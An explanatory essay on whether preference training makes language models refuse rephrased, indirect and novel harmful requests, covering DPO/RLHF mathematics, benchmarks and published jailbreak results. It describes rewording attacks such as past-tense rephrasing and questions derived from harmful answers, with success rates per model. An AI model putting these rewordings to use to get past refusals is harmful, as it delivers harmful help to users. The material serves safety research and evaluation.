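# Does preference training that makes a model safe on direct harmful requests also make it safe on rephrased and indirect ones?

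## Direct, rephrased, indirect and out-of-category requests

The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train their language models to decline harmful requests, such as writing malware or breaking into another person's email. Much of this safety comes from preference training, in which developers compare possible responses to the same request and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Researchers then usually test the model on requests that state the harm openly, and recent models mostly refuse those. Real users often write less plainly, and some choose their words to get past a refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that attacks on models have become harder, but that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Experiments can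 test whether preference training protects against such requests as well as it does against open ones, but the answer depends a good deal on what researchers count.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed a neural network an enormous quantity of text and adjust its internal weights to make it better at predicting the next piece. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information, but it does not converse, and learning to predict text does not by itself make it answer or refuse reliably. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user types the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies the right name, then goes on to write about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar.

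In the next step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example responses and train the model to imitate them word by word. The model learns to answer questions rather than just continue text, and if the examples include refusals, it also starts to refuse.

Preference training usually follows SFT. SFT gives the model a response to copy, whereas a preference comparison includes a better and a worse response to the same request, so the model can also learn what to avoid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons in two steps. Developers first train a second model, the reward model, on people's choices so that it can score any response. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses,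 without a reward model.

In safety training, a typical preference pair consists of a refusal and a harmful answer. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, the model being trained writes three answers to each harmful prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. If these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the chosen response and the unsafe answer the rejected one. The preferred response doesn't have to be a flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI method that grades the content of the output, so a model can also score well by offering cautions or a safe alternative.

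*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the published recipe of Olmo 3, an open model, which uses 2.1 million examples for SFT and then 150,000 preference pairs. Most of the pairs cover ordinary tasks like chat and mathematics. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the mix, contributes 2,203 pairs, or about 1.5%.

A few thousand pairs, or even a few hundred thousand, must then represent every harmful request that anyone might type. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) calls this weakness fundamental, because developers have a finite set of examples and the space of possible inputs is effectively unbounded. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) similarly argues that nobody can put every rewording of every harmful request into the training data, so safety depends on generalisation from a few examples per harm.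 A model generalises in this sense when it behaves as intended on inputs that were not in its training data.

There are some grounds for relying on preference training to generalise. Lambert writes that RLHF generalises far better across domains than instruction fine-tuning does, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which preference training carried over from English to other languages. But success across languages does not guarantee success across phrasings or harms. Training data can also cover harms unevenly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorted the prompts of one training set and three safety tests by type of harm. The types that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of the training set and 39% of the test prompts.

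### Four kinds of request

Suppose someone wants to get into a former partner's email account. In a direct request, the person says so and asks how to do it, so the harmful aim is clear from the words alone. When researchers reword a direct request, they call the original the seed prompt.

A rephrased request has the same aim in different words, tense, style or framing. The person might ask about the break-in as a historical event, give the question to a character in a story, or replace the alarming verb with a bland one. A wording built to defeat a model's refusals is called a jailbreak. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a successful jailbreak as a failure of invariance, because the response changes with the wording even though the intent is the same. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026),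 Gemma-4-31B answered 1.9% of 647 requests in their bluntest wording and 52.6% of the same requests in their softest.

In an indirect request, the reader must infer the aim from context, from the parts of the request or from its consequences. For example, someone mentions in passing that an account belongs to a former partner, and some lines later asks an ordinary question about how account recovery works. Someone locked out of their own account could ask the same question, so a reader can recognize the harm only by connecting the question to the remark about ownership. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) distinguishes explicit risk, which shows in the words, from implicit risk, which a reader must infer from context. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) builds its tests on the same contrast. In one condition, a long text contains the harmful request word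 for word, and in another, the model must assemble the request from pieces in different places.

An out-of-category request asks for a type of harm, or targets a group of people, that the safety training data did not contain. Suppose the data had many examples about breaking into accounts but none about ruining a reputation. The same person now asks, as plainly as in the direct request, for a batch of false reviews to ruin the former partner's small business.

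Saglam and Kalogerias distinguish how a prompt is built from what its author intends, since the two can vary independently. Rephrased and indirect requests change the construction but keep the aim, so a researcher can compare each one with a direct request for the same thing and ask why the model treated them differently. Out-of-category requests change the aim. If a model answers more of them than direct requests, that comparison alone cannot show whether the training left them out, people disagree more about whether they are harmful, or the model was already more likely to comply with them before the training.

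The border between rephrased and indirect requests is blurry, because each alarming word that a rewording drops leaves the reader a little more to infer. Softer wording can also turn a request into a milder one that a model would be right to answer. For example, someone who asks how burglars worked in the nineteenth century may only want to know the history. Andriushchenko and Flammarion deal with this by grading each response against the original direct request, so that usable instructions count as a failure and a harmless history lesson does not.

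### Counting failures

Most tests take their direct requests from a few public collections. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), contains about 500 harmful instructions, which most safety-trained models refuse when asked directly. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only and 110 with an image. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. StrongREJECT, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), has 313 detailed questions in six categories of harm that the major providers all prohibit. All four collections consist mostly of direct requests. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on triggering cues, which are words and phrases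 whose negative meaning openly signals harm.

Studies usually measure safety by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Researchers use the term for plain requests as well as deliberate attacks. Some studies send each request once, while others try several times and count a success if any try works. Andriushchenko and Flammarion allow 20 rewordings per request. More tries can only raise the ASR, so if two kinds of request get different numbers of tries, some of the difference in their ASRs may come from that.

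The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response is harmful, and the choice of judge can greatly change the ASR. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. A simple rule that searches for stock phrases matched the experts' majority view 56% of the time, while the language model Llama-3-70B, given written guidelines, matched it 90.7% of the time. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested GPT-4o mini on 100 direct requests, the ASR was 1% with GPT-4 as judge and 34% with a rule-based judge.

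Even good judges can apply different standards. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues count a response as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what the user asked, even if the resulting code has mistakes, because they want to measure refusal separately from skill. In StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues give a refusal zero and score any other response between 0 and 1 by how specific and convincing it is. A willing but vague reply about the former partner's account could therefore count as a full failure under HarmBench and as close to harmless under StrongREJECT.

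A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but would be useless, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names two test sets for this, XSTest and OR-Bench, made of harmless prompts with risky-looking language. The harmless half of JailbreakBench serves a similar purpose. For example, one harmful item asks for a plan for a fake charity, and its harmless partner asks for a description of businesses that have misused donations. In the running example, the partner would be a question from someone who has forgotten their own password.

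### Two measures and an invented example

Call any rephrased, indirect or out-of-category request a shifted request. The safety gap compares shifted and direct requests for one model at one moment:

safety gap = ASR(shifted) − ASR(direct)

The relative reduction compares one kind of request before and after training:

relative reduction = 1 − ASR(after) / ASR(before)

The invented model below answers many harmful requests before preference training and far fewer afterwards.

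| Invented model A | ASR before | ASR after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Rephrased requests | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Safety gap | 40 points | 10 points | |

Preference training removed three quarters of model A's failures on both direct and rephrased requests. The trained model still answers twice as many rephrased requests as direct ones, but that ratio was the same before training. In percentage points, the failure rate fell more on rephrased requests (60 points) than on direct ones (30 points). The remaining gap is therefore not evidence that the training worked less well on rephrased requests.

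Now take a model B with the same starting figures, which ends at 4% on direct requests and 40% on rephrased ones. These are relative reductions of 90% and 50%, so the training worked much better on direct requests. The safety gap still shrank, from 40 points to 36, so a narrower gap does not prove that protection carried over evenly.

*PLOT* (2026), which proposes a new method of preference training, also reports a result like this for ordinary DPO on the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one of its test settings, DPO lowered the ASR on HarmBench's standard items from 26.3% to 4.2%, and on its contextual items, which add a passage of background to the request, from 50% to 18%. The gap between the two sets shrank from about 24 points to about 14, but the ASR fell by 84% on the standard items and by 64% on the contextual ones. The contextual items ask for different things from the standard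 ones, however, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about the effect of wording.

The relative reduction also has weaknesses. It is unstable when the ASR is already low. For example, a fall from two harmful answers in 100 to one is a 50% reduction, but it rests on a single response. It also requires a copy of the model from before preference training. Researchers who work with open models often have one, but those who test a finished commercial model usually don't and can report only the gap. Even then, a high ASR in the finished model limits how large the relative reduction could have been. Because no ASR can exceed 100%, a model that answers half of all rephrased requests after training cannot have had a relative reduction above 50% on them. If there is good reason to think that the same training removed nearly all of its failures on direct requests, then it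 was less effective on rephrased ones.

Any relative reduction above zero on shifted requests supports the claim that preference training lowers the ASR on them. The stronger claim, that it lowers the ASR on shifted requests as much as on direct ones, would require the two relative reductions to be about equal. Both claims are true of model A. For model B, the training helped with rephrased requests, but much less than it helped with direct ones.

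## What preference training rewards and what it leaves open

Preference training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from favouring the preferred responses. The formula for the loss shows that the training determines little about how the model responds to requests that are not in the training data.

### One DPO update

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the video company Bilibili trained a small chat model. One of the safety prompts is a request for instructions on creating a harmful computer virus. The chosen response is a refusal to give steps or guidance, and the rejected response is the model's own answer after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team also tried refusals written by people, but that wording was improbable under the SFT model, and training towards it made the model refuse too often and lose other skills. The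 team instead instructed the SFT model to refuse and used the refusals it generated.

DPO compares two copies of the model. One copy changes during training, and the other, the reference model, stays fixed. The reference is normally the SFT model, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, so the two copies start out identical. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for one pair, which takes two lines to write out:

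m = β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ]

loss = −log σ(m)

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability of response y after prompt x under the model in training, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model. Each logarithm inside the brackets is a log-ratio, positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if less. The constant β sets how strongly the method discourages departures from the reference model, and m is the margin between the two responses. The logistic function, σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), converts the margin into the predicted probability that a person would prefer the chosen response. The full loss is the average over all training pairs.

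The table follows the virus pair with β = 0.1, the value that Bilibili used. The log-ratios are invented.

| | Log-ratio of refusal | Log-ratio of harmful answer | m | σ(m) | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| After some updates | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Another possible outcome | −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

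In the second row, the refusal is about seven times as probable as under the reference, and the harmful answer is about one twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. The next update again pushes the refusal up and the harmful answer down, but less strongly, because the gradient weight, σ(−m), has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38. A pair therefore has the most effect when the model ranks it wrongly, and little further effect once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin.

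The third row has the same loss, although the refusal has become less probable than at the start. The formula contains only the difference between the two log-ratios, so the loss can be the same for a model that has learned to refuse and one that has become less likely to give either response.

### Prompts outside the training set

The training loss is averaged over only the training prompts. Two models that give identical probabilities to every response in the training pairs therefore have the same loss, even if they behave differently on other prompts. For example, model C might refuse any request for a virus, however the user words it, while model D refuses only if the request contains "virus" or some other triggering cue. A developer who looks only at the loss can't tell which of the two the training has produced.

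A model's response to a prompt outside the preference data also depends heavily on the model that training started from. Preference training begins with a copy of the SFT model, and the loss has no term for that prompt, so the response can change only as a side effect of updates for other prompts. If those updates don't affect it, the model will answer as the SFT model would have.

The mathematics behind DPO makes this more precise. Rafailov and colleagues start from an ideal model that earns as much reward as possible while paying a penalty for moving away from the reference. For any two responses to the same prompt, that model satisfies

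odds after training = odds under the reference × e^(reward gap / β)

where the reward gap is the reward of one response minus the reward of the other. In DPO, β times a response's log-ratio plays the role of the reward, so researchers call it the implicit reward. In the second row of the table, the implicit rewards are 0.2 for the refusal and −0.3 for the harmful answer. The gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of refusing by e⁵, or about 148. If these were the only two possible responses, the refusal rate on this prompt would have risen from 13% to 96%.

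Suppose the reference model also refuses a blandly worded version of the request 13% of the time. If none of the reward gap carries over to the new wording, the refusal rate stays at 13%. If a fifth of it carries over, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of only 2.7, and the refusal rate reaches 29%. A reference model that already refused the bland version 90% of the time would be mostly safe on it without DPO. Some of a finished model's safety on rephrased requests may therefore come from SFT, which is another reason to test the model before and after preference training.

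### What RLHF changes

The reward model in RLHF learns from the same kind of comparison. Its loss is also −log σ(m), but here m is the refusal's score minus the harmful answer's score. If the reward model gives the refusal 1.2 and the harmful answer 0.7, m is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, as before.

Next, the developers take a prompt from a pool and have the language model write a new response. The reward model scores it, and the training algorithm subtracts a penalty of β times the response's log-ratio to get a net score. The algorithm then makes responses with high net scores more probable. With the scores above, if the log-ratios are +2 for the refusal and −3 for the harmful answer, the net scores are 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 and 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. Because these are equal, shifting probability from one response to the other would not raise the average net score. In this ideal case, RLHF produces the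 same model as the second row of the table.

Real training runs differ from the ideal in two ways that matter for reworded requests. First, the reward model can score responses that no person has compared. If the language model writes a new harmful answer, a good reward model will give it a low score. Ordinary DPO with a fixed dataset directly adjusts only the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Second, the pool of prompts can be larger and more varied than the set of comparisons, because the prompts need no human labels. A developer could add ten rewordings of the virus request without paying anyone to judge the answers.

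However, this helps only if the reward model scores those answers correctly. If it was trained mostly on blunt requests, it may score a harmful reply to a blandly reworded request as helpful, and RLHF will then make that reply more likely. Safety therefore has to generalise to new wordings in both the reward model and the language model. RLHF also averages over a finite pool of prompts, so, like DPO, it does not determine how models C and D behave on prompts outside that pool.

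### When DPO makes refusals less likely

The case in the third row of the table, where the loss falls while the chosen responses become less probable, happens in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability has to go to other responses. This does little harm if those responses mean much the same as the chosen one, but they can also mean the opposite.

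To test the effect on safety, the researchers took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench collection, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above other responses, and if both responses were of the same type, a separate reward model ranked them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

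The training was meant only to increase refusals, yet the refusal rate on unsafe training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusals fell by similar amounts on test prompts that the training had not included.

The main cause was the choice of pairs. For more than 70% of the prompts, the model had written two refusals, so the training taught it to prefer one refusal to a very similar one. A smaller experiment with one-word answers shows why this can backfire. When the researchers trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the update moves the model in the direction of the chosen word's numbers minus the rejected word's. Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels much of what they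 have in common, including the negative meaning, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues scored how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen response fell during training. The number of characters that differed between the responses did not predict the fall. When the researchers trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusals increased. DPO also worked as intended on a human-labelled set of responses from many different models.

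Likelihood displacement is therefore avoidable. Pairing each refusal with an unsafe answer, as in *How I Aligned Your Model*, should exclude most of the damaging cases. But removing near-identical pairs does not fix the weakness in the DPO loss itself. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell gradually under DPO but stayed high under an altered loss.

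### How far the implicit reward generalises

A falling loss is also weak evidence of how well the model would rank responses to new prompts. Researchers can test this directly, because the implicit reward can score any response. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implicit reward with ordinary reward models trained on the same data in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and counted how often each method scored the preferred response above the other.

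On new examples from the training dataset, the separate reward model and the implicit reward did about equally well, with the separate model ahead in 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, both became less accurate, but the separate reward model was ahead more than 90% of the time. The implicit reward's reported drop in accuracy was 3% on average and 7% at most. In one test, both were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, so that mainly the prompts changed, and the separate reward model again did better.

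The difference also affected the results of further training. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, choosing the preferred responses with either the separate reward model or the implicit reward. The model trained with the separate reward model beat GPT-4 on 13.9% of the prompts in a general test of instruction following, against 11.1% for the one trained with the implicit reward. These gaps are modest, and the experiments cover chat, instruction following and summaries, not whether a model refuses a reworded harmful request.

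Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in a follow-up study, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds of reward model on questions about whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four phrasings of agreement, and the rejected ones were four phrasings of disagreement. Both kinds ranked these phrasings perfectly. When the researchers replaced them with paraphrases, the separate reward models still got every pair right, while the implicit reward got about 2% right, far worse than guessing. Training had raised the implicit reward for particular words, and the reward for other words with the same meaning could fall.

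That experiment paraphrased responses, not requests, so its 2% figure does not mean that DPO fails on 98% of rephrased requests. It suggests that DPO may suppress one harmful answer but leave a differently worded one available. After training on general chat, DPO's implicit reward was more accurate than separate reward models on unfamiliar subject matter (72.0% against 62.1% on mathematics and code) but less accurate on paraphrased or translated chat responses (60.2% against 66.5%). *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rates RLHF's generalisation beyond its training data as strong and says that DPO gives up generalisation for simplicity. On this evidence, that comparison is too simple, because which method generalises better depends on what changes between training and use.

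### Good training figures and no refusals

A model may rank the two training responses perfectly and still write neither. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three attempts to use DPO to make a Brazilian Portuguese model of about 1.7 billion parameters safe, none of which stopped it from complying with harmful requests.

The first two attempts used an earlier version of the model. One took its pairs from an existing collection of harmful material, and the training over-optimised without improving safety. The other used the model's own harmful answers as rejected responses and good refusals as chosen ones, with β = 0.1. After 153 steps, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The third attempt used the newer model and included a public dataset of about 28,400 pairs of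 harmless and harmful responses. The result was the same, although the report gives no training margin.

The margin compares two complete responses supplied by the dataset, but when the model answers a user, it has to choose its own first word and then each word after that. The authors argue that if the model has a strong tendency to comply and the dataset is small, DPO can widen the margin between the two supplied responses without changing how the model begins its own answer.

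Training can make a particular refusal much more probable while the model still almost never writes it. In the second attempt, the average implicit reward of the chosen refusals was 0.85. With β = 0.1, that is a log-ratio of 8.5, so a typical refusal had become almost 5,000 times as probable as under the reference model. But any exact response of several sentences can be very improbable to begin with. A refusal that started at one in a billion would have risen only to about five in a million.

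The Manacá result is good evidence that developers should not judge safety by the training margin, but much weaker evidence about DPO in general. The model refused none of the 16 test requests, which is still compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about one in five. The paper's explanation also fits the third attempt less well, since 28,400 pairs is not an especially small dataset for a model of this size. Other small models, including the Llama model in *PLOT*, have responded well to DPO.

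Menezes and colleagues succeeded with a further round of SFT on refusals, mixed with harmless requests and general data. The newer model had refused roughly 1% to 3% of harmful requests, and after this round it refused 97.2% of 218 new ones. SFT trains the model to produce the refusal word by word from the start, so it directly trains the opening of the response, which DPO had failed to change.

### Where generalisation can come from

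Since the loss has no term for unseen prompts, any protection there has to come from what the model has in common across prompts. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, work out how this happens in a simplified case, in which each response is a single word and training changes only the model's last layer. The margin on a new prompt then changes at a rate proportional to

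the average over training pairs of: gradient weight × response overlap × prompt overlap

The gradient weight is σ(−m) for the training pair, as in the table. The response overlap is positive if the new prompt and the training prompt call for the same choice, such as refusing over complying, and negative if they call for opposite choices. The prompt overlap measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two prompts are.

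If the model represents a bland rewording almost exactly as it represents the direct request, the refusal margin grows at almost the same rate on both. If the overlap is a fifth as large, the margin on the rewording initially grows a fifth as fast, which would produce the weak protection in the earlier example. If there is no overlap, the model keeps its old behaviour on the rewording. Most of these representations come from pretraining and SFT, so the effect of preference training on rewordings depends on whether the model has already learned to group requests by their aim. Studies of models' internal representations can test whether it has.

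When a training set consists of direct requests, their gradient weights shrink as the model learns to refuse them. At a margin of 3, for example, the weight is below 0.05. Further training then changes the model little, even if it still answers reworded versions of those requests.

Real models are more complicated, because training normally changes every layer and responses have many words. Even so, experiments confirm that DPO updates affect responses to prompts outside the training data. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) followed two small models and found that, throughout training, the updates moved them towards the responses that the finished models gave to unfamiliar prompts. The part of DPO that makes rejected responses less likely began to contribute later in training, which the study suggests may help DPO generalise better than SFT. However,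 the finished model's responses may still be unsafe, as the falling refusal rates on SORRY-Bench's test prompts show.

Developers have the most control over the training prompts. Each reworded harmful request they add creates a training pair that overlaps strongly with similar rewordings and still has a large gradient weight if the model answers the request. Harmless requests with alarming words are also useful because they counteract a rule like model D's, which refuses whenever a triggering cue appears. The preferred response to these requests is to help, so their response overlap with harmful requests is negative.

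What a model learns from preference data depends on the proportions of different examples as well as their range. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three possible responses, unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. In this case, DPO can learn the intended preference, learn the reverse or leave the model unchanged, depending only on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Adding a few reworded requests to a dataset of mostly blunt ones may therefore improve safety on rewordings less than expected.

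## Tests with rephrased requests

The best-known tests of rephrased requests use finished models such as GPT-4o, which have been through SFT, RLHF or DPO and often other steps. Commercial services may also block some requests before they reach the model. These tests therefore measure how well a developer's combined safety measures carry over to new wordings, and they cannot isolate the effect of preference training. They can still show that a model whose training included preference training is less safe on rephrased requests than on direct ones.

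### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a very simple rewording, which was to put the request in the past tense. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 20 versions of each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, all asking how people had done the thing in the past. They counted a request as a success if GPT-4 judged the answer to at least one version harmful. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each model.

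| Model | Direct | Past tense, 20 tries | Future tense, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

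GPT-4o's jump in ASR from 1% to 88% overstates the effect of the wording, because the past-tense requests had 20 chances to succeed. With one past-tense version per request, the ASR was still 57%. Since it could not have exceeded 100% without safety training, GPT-4o's training as a whole reduced it by at most 43% in relative terms. The training very probably reduced the ASR on direct requests, which was 1%, by much more.

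The future tense is a useful control because it also changes the wording and had 20 tries. It raised the ASR less than the past tense did for every model; for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 5% and 53% respectively. So the extra tries can't explain the whole effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models treat questions about history as more innocent, or that the training data contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events.

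The size of the effect depends on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as judge, the past-tense ASR was 65% for GPT-4o, 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9% for Llama-3 8B. With a rule-based judge, the figures were 73%, 61% and 32%. The ASR increased for every model in the main experiment under all three judges. Llama-3 8B's relatively low ASR may be partly due to its set-up, because the researchers gave it a standing instruction to avoid harmful content and ran the other models with their default instructions.

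GPT-4o was vulnerable to past-tense requests even though it resisted an older attack. That attack used strings of characters found by an automated search on another model. The strings made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 47% of the harmful requests, but the newer GPT-4o only 1%. With the same judge, the past-tense ASR was 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. R2D2, a research model trained further to resist such strings, had the highest past-tense ASR of all the models.

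For most models, rephrasing in the past tense worked on nearly every request about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decision-making. It worked less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain more words that make the harm obvious. It also worked better on requests for general knowledge than on requests for a specific piece of writing. Asking how people once made a weapon can produce the same instructions as a direct request, but a question about the past is little help to someone who wants a poem glorifying a particular event.

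The two o1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies. Their ASRs were still 84% and 78%, although many of the answers were less useful to an attacker, such as general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself. Summaries of the reasoning often included statements that the request might be harmful, but the model then answered because the question was about history. The filter OpenAI had put in front of these models was also weaker against rephrased requests, blocking 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

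### Training on past-tense examples

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also showed that developers can train this particular weakness away. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and tested it on the other 50. The training data also included ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations from roughly 900, which made refusals 30% of the data, to 19,000, which made them 2%.

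| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Over-refusal is the share of JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests that the model refused. The test is demanding because these requests cover the same topics as the harmful ones. The 5% mix eliminated the past-tense failures, but the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The 2% mix looks like a better tradeoff, since it cut the ASR by about two thirds and raised over-refusal by only three points. Llama-3 8B had a similar past-tense ASR (27%) but refused 19% of the harmless requests.

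In this experiment, refusals carried over from one set of harmful requests to another when the style of wording stayed the same. The original models had failed when the wording changed but the harm stayed the same. The researchers used SFT, not preference training, and tested only 50 requests. They also trained and tested on the same kind of rewording, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model became safer on other kinds.

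### Questions derived from answers

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested whether models also fail on natural questions that, unlike past-tense rewrites, nobody designed to get around a refusal. Their method, ReG-QA, works backwards from answers. A version of Google's PaLM 2 without safety training answers a seed prompt many times, and the researchers keep the answers that are harmful and long enough. GPT-4o then writes ten different questions that would lead to each answer. The process continues until there are about 1,000 different questions for each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests.

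The researchers asked GPT-4o only for varied questions that fit the answer, without mentioning refusals, and used no feedback from the model under test. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o paraphrase each seed prompt directly, again into about 1,000 versions. In a talk on this work, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) gives an example in which a small change is enough to get an answer. A model refuses to explain how to write an email that tricks people out of their bank details, but answers when asked what steps such a scheme commonly involves.

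For each method, the next table shows the percentage of seed prompts for which at least 1, 10 or 100 of the 1,000 questions got a harmful answer. It also shows the mean number of harmful answers per seed prompt.

| Model | Seed prompt, one try | Derived questions: 1 / 10 / 100 | Mean | Paraphrases: 1 / 10 / 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 89% / 68% / 8% | 36 | 67% / 38% / 6% | 22 |
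| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 89% / 68% / 13% | 45 | 68% / 33% / 8% | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 91% / 50% / 2% | 19 | 53% / 24% / 4% | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 99% / 89% / 53% | 123 | 92% / 84% / 69% | 264 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11% | 96% / 76% / 27% | 71 | 88% / 80% / 48% | 182 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 97% / 79% / 40% | 95 | 91% / 90% / 75% | 357 |

For 89% of the seed prompts, at least one related question got a harmful answer from GPT-4o, but on average only 36 in every 1,000 related questions did. The 89% figure matters for an attacker who can try many wordings, while the average is a better guide to how often a single related question would succeed. Even the lower rate is a safety gap, since GPT-4o answered none of the seed prompts on one try and only 3% of them when the researchers repeated each one 100 times.

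The first three models in the table refuse almost all the seed prompts, while the other three answer 11% to 35% of them on one try and 40% to 70% within 100 tries. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the first three had trained on these public prompts. The other three often answer close paraphrases too, and paraphrases got two to four times as many harmful answers from them as derived questions did. For the first three, derived questions, which move further from the original, led to more failures on average than paraphrases.

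Comparing the two groups also suggests that safety carries over to rewordings to some extent. On paraphrases, the models that often answer the seed prompts gave an average of 268 harmful answers per 1,000, and those that refuse them gave 21, which is 92% fewer. For derived questions, the averages were 97 and 33, or 66% fewer. The groups contain different models, not the same models before and after training, so these percentages do not measure how much training reduced harmful answers. But they are consistent with protection being strongest on familiar requests, nearly as strong on close paraphrases and weaker on requests that differ more. In the talk, Addepalli likewise concludes that safety training generalises "partly, but not completely".

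Derived questions can differ from the seed prompt in more than wording because they include details from the harmful answers. The judge assessed each response against the derived question, not the seed prompt, so a question that had drifted to a related topic could count as a success. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ASR fell as Addepalli and colleagues required the questions to be closer in meaning to the seed prompt, but it was still close to 80% at a similarity of 0.7 (the maximum is 1). Paraphrases are a cleaner test of wording alone, and they also exposed a gap in all three models that refuse the seed prompts.

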